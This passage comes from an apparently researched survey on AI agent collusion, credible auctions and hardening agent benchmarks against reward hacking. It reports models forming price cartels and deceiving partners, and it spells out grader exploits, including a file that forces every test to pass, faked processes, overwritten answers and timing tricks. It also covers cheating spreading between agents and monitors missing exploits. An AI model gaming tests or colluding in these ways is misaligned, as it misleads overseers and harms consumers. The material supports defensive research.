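Tran and Yu also tested GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' first prompt, in shorter runs. It matched price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Written reasoning did not reliably predict behaviour, since several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

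In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that high prices harm consumers whatever the reasoning behind them, and that outcomes are the only practical test because nobody can fully explain how a language model decides. But the cause of high prices matters for choosing a remedy. If nobody punishes price cuts, a new competitor can profit by undercutting the others, whereas an enforced cartel would respond with cuts of its own.

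Most experiments pair identical agents, while real firms differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues were mainly concerned with realism, so they varied these features one at a time in agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both focused on the long run | 22% |
| One of the two focused on the short run | 10% |
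| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One replaced by a simple learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences between firms usually weakened collusion. Model size was an exception, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following. Most of these experiments used markets with two firms. The results for three to five sellers suggest that such markets overstate the risk when there are many competitors, although three sellers did better than two.

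### Agents that can talk

Communication makes it easier for agents to coordinate, but coordinating is not always profitable. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models, over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to sellers and 100 to buyers, so the competitive price was 90. The main tests used GPT-4.1, with ten sessions per condition.

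When sellers could message each other, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average trade price was 90.5, compared with 87.7 without messages, but total profit was lower, at 451 compared with 613. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both measures, so the experiment doesn't show that messaging raised trade prices or profits. In another condition, sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission those who failed to maintain healthy margins. Trade prices rose to about 96, even when the sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages. Profits did not increase, possibly because sellers who held out for high prices sold less.

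Newer models have formed explicit cartels in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs. In one simulation, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), vending-machine operators all bought drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations.

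By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion by those three models, but they competed with each other in only four games. By the earlier formula for empty searches, that result is compatible with cartels forming in up to 53% of games.

### A seller who cheats

The rules of a second-price auction protect bidders only if the seller follows them. Suppose the two highest sealed bids are 0.95 and 0.70. The seller can claim the second-highest bid was 0.94 and charge that amount without the winner knowing. An auction is credible if the seller cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect alone.

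*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) reports that Akbarpour and Li proved that a single-item auction that earns the seller the most on average can have at most two of three properties: being credible, being strategyproof and finishing in one round. The table assumes that each auction uses the best reserve price.

| Auction | One round | Strategyproof | Credible |
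|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, sealed bids | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price, sealed bids | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the seller can't misstate the price. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The seller could invent a competitor to push the price higher, but doesn't know when the remaining bidder will leave.

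Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second-to-last bidder leaves at 0.70. The seller can stop there and collect 0.70. If the seller pushes the price to 0.80 instead, the last bidder will stay only if their value is above 0.80, which has a probability of two-thirds, so the seller would collect only 0.53 on average. This protects the last bidder, because the seller has no incentive to push the price up, but an ascending auction with small price steps can take a very large number of rounds.

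Cryptography can offer a way around the conflict. In a design by Ferreira and Weinberg, bidders first submit commitments, which hide their bids but lock them in, and then reveal the bids in a second round. The seller must therefore plant any fake bids before seeing the real ones. The guarantee assumes that the seller can't break the cryptography, and it fails for some distributions in which extremely high values are possible. In those cases, even with a single buyer, a cheating seller could earn unlimited revenue on average, while the best honest auction earns a fixed amount. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later extensions to some, but not all, sales with several winners.

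### Programs that read each other's code

If the participants are programs that can read each other's code, replacing one program can change what the others report, so the proof's assumption that the others' reports stay fixed no longer holds.

Suppose a seller runs two second-price auctions, each for one item, and two bidders value each item at 10. If both bid honestly, each item sells for 10 and neither bidder gains anything. Now suppose each bidder uses a program that checks whether the other bidder is running the same program. If so, the bidder whose name comes first alphabetically bids 10 on the first item only, and the other bids 10 on the second item only. Otherwise, the program bids 10 on both. When both use this program, each gets an item for free and gains 10. If one bidder switches to an honest program, the other's program bids on both items, so both gain nothing. Honest bids are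 still best against any fixed set of bids, but a bidder who chooses an honest program gives up a gain of 10.

A rule that requires identical code is brittle, since even a harmless edit would end the cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that instead look for proofs about each other's behaviour, and checks its results in Lean. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting is always better against a fixed choice by the other player, so ordinary players both defect.

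One program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other as long as k is large enough, and neither owner can gain by switching programs. Each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems circular, but Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S is provable, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, which makes S true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove S.

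Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs would play against each other. Their Lean formalization has about 159,000 lines, most written by language-model agents. A few outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, so they analysed both possible answers. They then simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. Every sampled population ended in full cooperation under one answer, and 96% did under the other.

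Real AI agents can seldom read each other's code, but they may know that they run on the same model. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also varied how much each program learned about the other. Cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more, except in narrow ranges where they knew little. They also proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game.

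Hiding information about the agents can therefore prevent this kind of collusion, but not the tacit collusion in repeated markets, where agents need only see each other's prices. The proofs also concern simple programs with an idealised ability to search for proofs. Running these searches is computationally impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved how the programs would behave without running them.

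## Patching rules after an exploit is found

Most graders and regulations come with no proof that they are safe, so their designers usually repair the rules each time someone finds an exploit. Language models can now both find exploits and repair the rules, and researchers have begun to test whether many rounds of attack and repair make a mechanism safe. Most of the evidence concerns graders for AI agents, because each round takes few resources and a program records every success.

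### How many graders need repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task without doing the work, and did not show them the grader. The agents passed 4,848 times, and a language-model judge classed 3,632 of these passes as exploits. At least one exploit worked on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, exploits worked on 47 of 89 tasks.

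The number of affected tasks is uncertain. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) also reported 3,632 exploits, but counted 323 affected tasks out of 1,968, including only 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Both papers count 238 affected tasks in the SETA benchmark, so the whole difference comes from the Terminal Bench family, whose benchmarks share tasks. The two teams probably handled the duplicates differently. Neither count measures how often agents cheat unprompted, because the researchers asked for exploits.

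In one task, agents had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. To pass, they installed empty packages with the right names, ran a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that prints them. A patch that checks the command leaves the other two exploits open. In another task, agents had to write a script that copies a disk image. One agent's script instead gave the original file a second name. The grader accepted this because it was written to check only that a file with the right contents existed, which makes the exploit a loophole and not a bug.

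### The hacker-fixer loop

Many benchmarks run the grader on the machine where the agent has been working, which lets the agent tamper with the grader. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) passed almost every task in the coding benchmark SWE-bench by adding a nine-line file that the test software loads automatically. The file changes every test result to a pass.

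Zeng and colleagues therefore move the grader to a separate sandbox before they start repairing it. They run a reference solution, note which files it changes, and use this to list the files that a submission may pass to the grader. The hacker-fixer loop then repeats these steps up to 15 times:

1. An attacker reads the grader's code and the list of files, and gets three attempts to pass the task without doing it. A judge decides whether a successful attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
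2. A fixer studies the exploit and proposes a patch to the grader, the list of files or the agent's working environment.
3. A reviewer rejects the patch if it weakens the grader's checks or changes what the task requires.
4. The patched grader must accept every stored honest solution.
5. A solver that has seen only the original instructions must still be able to complete the task.

If a patch fails any check, the fixer receives the reasons and tries again. In one case, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that the new solver's program needed. The fixer added the file and kept the new defences.

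Without the last three steps, the fixer could block exploits by rejecting almost everything. Zhong and colleagues came close to this in an earlier version of the loop, which they ran on KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor programs. By round 8, the graders blocked every test attack and every honest solution. The patches had blocked the standard way of loading such programs, and nobody noticed because the loop checked them against a single reference solution that didn't use that method. Relaxing two patches restored honest solving to more than 90% without letting the attacks back in.

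### Attacks by stronger models

In their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can protect a grader from stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the graders of 102 Terminal Bench tasks for about $1.50 per task. Three stronger models attacked the graders before and after repair, with three attempts per task under each condition. The table shows the success rates per attempt.

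| Attacker | Sees only the task | Also sees known exploits | Also sees the grader | Honest solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The repairs worked well against attackers who could not see the grader, and the rate of honest solving changed by only about two percentage points. They worked much less well against attackers who could read the grader's code. Opus 5 still beat 73 of the 102 graders at least once in three attempts.

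Moving the grader to its own sandbox accounted for much of the improvement against attackers who could not read it. Before any patching, the move cut Opus 5's success rate with known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%. But it made little difference when Opus 5 could read the grader, and those attacks still succeeded 96.1% of the time. A separate sandbox stops an agent from tampering with the grader, but doesn't fix a grader that checks the wrong thing.

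The loop also did better than a single repair. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated grader and had the fixer respond to all of them with one patch. When Opus 5 could see the grader, 83.3% of its attacks then succeeded, compared with 63.1% after the loop. Without the checks on patches, the single repair lowered the attack success rate to 72.5%, but honest solving fell to 83.0%.

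An astronomy programming task shows why repeated patching helps. The single patch added tests that relied on a comparison function the submission could overwrite. The loop made a similar mistake, but the next attack exposed it. Later rounds dealt with submissions that faked answers, skipped tests or exited early. Opus 5 beat the single-patch grader in all three attempts and the loop's grader in none. However, the loop cost six times as much as the single patch, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

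Results on other benchmarks were similar or worse. On 155 SETA tasks, attackers who could see the repaired grader succeeded in 66% to 74% of attempts, and Gemini's honest solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, attackers succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts when they could see the repaired grader and almost never when they could not. Zhong and colleagues had reported a 0% attack success rate on KernelBench after repair, but their test attackers never saw the grader.

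### What it means when the loop stops

The loop labels a grader "robust" if the attacker fails three times in a row after at least one patch has been accepted. If those attempts were independent, an attacker with a 63% chance of success on each would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The label is also based only on the attacker used in the loop, which was weaker than the models in the final tests.

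In one KernelBench task, the agent had to write a program that averages a large array of numbers on a graphics processor. The exploits and patches followed one another like this:

| Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved correct answers with zeros and return zeros | Transfer only the solution file |
| Read the saved answers and return them | Run the submission before the answers exist |
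| Alter the reference program that produces the answers | Protect the reference program |
| Compute correctly when tested, then return zeros when timed | Check every timed result |
| Compute once and reuse the result, since the input never changes | Use a new input each time |

The attacker then failed three times, and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found another exploit, which did the calculation on the CPU while the grader timed only the GPU.

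More rounds help. When Opus 5 could see the grader, its success rate fell from 96.1% before the first round to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. At the pace of the last five rounds, reaching zero would take about 80 more, and the decline had been slowing.

### When a patch loop can end

Suppose, as an idealisation, that a mechanism has n exploits, each patch permanently removes at least one, and no patch creates another. The loop of finding and patching exploits then ends after at most n patches. The final mechanism is safe only if the attacker finds an exploit whenever one remains. The auction repair described earlier can guarantee this because a solver checks every case.

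New openings can make the process much longer. If each patch removes one exploit and creates m new ones on average, the expected number of patches is

```
n / (1 − m)     for m below 1
```

Fixing ten exploits takes 20 patches on average if half of the patches create a new exploit, and 100 if nine in ten do. If each patch creates an average of one or more new exploits, the expected number of patches is infinite.

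Researchers usually know that the set of exploits is small only when they planted the exploits themselves. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 coding tasks with eight kinds of planted weakness, and repaired the graders during training. Over the whole run, exploits made up 36.9% of the model's answers without repairs and 0.06% with repairs, which the system also copied to similar tasks. The share of separate coding tasks that the model could solve in eight tries rose from 21.7% to 46.7%.

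Lu and colleagues argue that repairs must continue during training because new exploits appear as the model improves. They still gave the full reward for an answer that triggered a repair, so the model gained nothing by hiding what it had done. In a comparison run that penalised answers when a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning, the monitor eventually caught less than 1% of the exploits. On other tasks, whose only weakness was too few test cases, repairs during training reduced exploits tenfold.

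Rules written in prose offer far more ways to comply without doing what the designer wanted. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write grading rubrics for medical questions and an attacker write useless answers that met them. The attacker won unless an honest answer scored at least 0.2 higher. Nearly 99% of the rubrics were exploitable before repair. Each rubric was repaired at most twice and then used for training, even if the attacker could still beat it with a new exploit. The repairs still helped, since adding the attacker raised the trained model's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points in one setting.

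Patches often block one example of an exploit and leave its mechanism intact, as many patches to the simulated regulations did. *P2Patch* (Tayebi, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary software. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, a different exploit worked after a patch had blocked the original one. Wang and colleagues patched ten agent benchmarks and then attacked them again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but they reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. The patches to the other six left the underlying design unchanged, for example by still letting the agent and the grader share an environment. In the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of repair brought the share below 10%, and in two of these it fell to zero against that attacker.

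Patches can also create new loopholes. In the averaging task, the second patch ran the submission before the reference program, which probably let the submission alter that program. In the earlier KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 76% to 2% after two rounds of patching, rose to 61% after five, and reached zero after eight. These figures are for graders in which the researchers had relaxed overly strict patches. Before they did so, the round-5 grader stopped all of these attacks but accepted no honest solutions.

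Some graders cannot be patched because they lack the necessary evidence. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as deleting the file without overwriting it, so the designers would have to give the grader access to the underlying disk to check for the overwrites.

### How cheating spreads between agents

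Other agents may learn an exploit while developers prepare a patch. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report a task that could not be completed. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

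Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code that marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected, but most still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

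Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Approval matters because agents copied the same code more often when it was marked as accepted. But a rejected cheat still contains working code for passing a test that honest code fails, which would explain why rejection only partly protects against copying.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, one planted cheater raised the cheating rate to 30% within a few rounds, although nobody cheated on the second. Warnings from honest agents kept the rate at 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Once it had, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

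Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for this kind of spread. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the grader. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u its chance of solving the task honestly when none is. When cheats are rare, their share of the passing submissions is multiplied at each step by

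```
R = kθ / u
```

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.625 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, so cheating dies out. If they solve only 40% honestly, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. Cheating therefore spreads more easily on harder tasks, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat, and their ranking depends on the experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In one test by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied an exploit in 74% of its submissions after seeing five examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.2%. Vaid's evidence is limited because the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

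### Publishing exploits and patches

Publishing an exploit before repairing the grader helps attackers. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, descriptions of eight known exploits raised Opus 5's success rate on unrepaired graders from 69.9% to 95.4%. On repaired graders, the same descriptions lowered the success rate from 12.1% to 5.2%, probably because they directed the attacker to routes that no longer worked. Publishing an exploit after the repair therefore poses little risk to that grader and can help people who maintain similar ones. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the final grader for one task included patches that fixers had developed for 13 other tasks.

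Publishing the repaired grader itself is riskier, since seeing it raised Opus 5's success rate from 12.1% to 63.1%. A benchmark's owner can keep the grader secret, but tax laws, auction rules and blockchain protocols have to be public, so the 63.1% rate is the better guide to how well repeated patching might protect them.

Working exploit code needs more care than a description of the flaw. Vaid's results suggest that, until the exploit stops working, its code should be kept out of records that other agents read, even if the record marks it as rejected. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading. Vaid also recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

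Published exploits can also end up in training data. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on synthetic documents about a testing environment and its weaknesses, then used reinforcement learning with an exploitable grader. All four learned to use the exploits, although their instructions never mentioned them. *Terminal Wrench*, a public dataset from Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), contains the 3,632 exploits from the benchmark audit with full records of how the agents carried them out. Defenders can test against these realistic attacks, but training a model on the records could teach it the same exploits.
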